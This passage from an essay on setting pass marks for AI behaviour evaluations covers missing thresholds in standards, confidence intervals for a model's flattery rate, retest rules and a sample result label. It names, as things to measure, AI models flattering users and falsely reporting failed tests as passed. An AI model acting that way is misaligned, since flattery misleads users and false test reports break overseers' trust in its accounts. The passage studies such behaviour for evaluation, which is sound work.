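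ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, also doesn't give a pass mark. It sets requirements for procedures and governance but doesn't specify the measurements needed to show that a model is within acceptable limits (MLCommons, 2026). Goel and colleagues suggest that companies following the standard set a maximum acceptable Resilience Gap for each hazard before release. This would be a pass mark for a disposition, but they don't propose a value. A company would also need a limit on the score under attack, because a system that goes from 60% violating replies to 62% under attack has a gap of only 2 points, while one that goes from 1% to 9% has a gap of 8.

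Banks in the United States have even less guidance. The Federal Reserve revised its guidance on model risk in April 2026, but a footnote quoted in the MLCommons letter excludes generative and agentic AI from it.

A developer that wants a usable pass mark therefore has to write its own, such as "The model knowingly reports failed tests as passed in at most 1 in 1,000 rollouts of our coding scenarios". The developer still has to justify the limit of 1 in 1,000, for example by estimating how much each false report harms users and how many get past other safeguards.

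### What to print beside the label

Printing the score next to the grade is easy. The sample labels in MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* already do this for the overall grade (B+ and 0.70, for example), but they show only letters for particular behaviours, including avoiding sycophancy. A score can look more exact than it is, though. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report that experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed (a kappa of 0.667), and that the ranking of models changed with the weight given to each part.

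The evaluator should fix the cut, the judge, the scenarios and the reference before seeing any results. The published result should state how far the score is from the cut and how uncertain the score is. For the invented developer's model, which flattered in 12 of 100 rollouts, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 20%. The 15% cut is well inside that range, so the "moderate" grade was much less certain than it looked.

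A company that must decide today should use the cost calculation, but one that can run more tests can also call the result undetermined. With a cut at 15% and 100 rollouts, the developer could pass models with 8 or fewer flattering rollouts, fail those with 22 or more, and retest the rest. A model with a long-run rate of exactly 15% would then have less than a 5% chance of a clear pass and less than a 5% chance of a clear fail. The retest zone is wide because 100 rollouts is a small test. With 1,000 rollouts, it would shrink to roughly 13% to 17%, and a model with a long-run rate of 12% would have about an 85% chance of a clear pass.

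Retesting also needs rules. A model with a long-run flattery rate of 20% has a 13% chance of producing 15 or fewer flattering rollouts in one test. If the developer can test it three times and keep the best result, the chance rises to 34%. The developer should decide in advance how many rollouts a retest will have, and base the verdict on either the retest alone or all the results pooled.

A complete entry for the invented model might look like this:

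| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Undetermined |
| Score | 12 of 100 rollouts scored 7 or more for flattery |
| Margin of error | 7% to 20% |
| Cut | 15%, fixed before testing |
| Distance to the cut | 3 percentage points |
| Grounds for the cut | Estimated cost of bad advice equals estimated benefit |
| Versions | Model, judge, scoring guide and scenarios, each with a date |
| Valid until | The next model update, or six months |
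| Next step | No public release before a retest with 1,000 new scenarios |

The line on validity follows a suggestion in the MLCommons letter to limit each claim to a defined use and give it a system version and an expiry date, instead of making a single claim that a system is "safe". MLCommons is also planning a simple risk label for buyers and other non-specialists, which is compatible with this suggestion if the label comes with an entry like this one.

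### Whether nuance weakens a firm line

Under the rule in the last line of the table, a model with an undetermined result stays unreleased until the developer produces better evidence. Critics may object that scores, margins and a third verdict give developers room to argue, and that a firm line is easier to enforce. This would be a serious problem if "undetermined" had no consequences, because the developer has a strong incentive to present such a result as a pass. The rule keeps the line just as firm, and uncertainty delays the developer's release instead of putting users at risk.

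With that protection, even a model well within the limit can miss a clear pass. A model with a long-run rate of 8% would do so about 41% of the time in a test of 100 rollouts, and its developer would then have to pay for a larger test and accept a delay. For mild flattery, the larger test may not be worth it, and a single cut based on how serious each kind of error is would be enough. For behaviour that could cause serious harm, a few hundred more rollouts are a small expense.

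A label without a score doesn't prevent evasion either. A developer can tune a model until it falls just under the cut, and only the published score would show how close it came. A developer can also keep its model out of the results. The Chinese edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met the conditions for inclusion but are missing because their providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. A regulator that wants a firm pass mark also has to require the test and the publication of its score.
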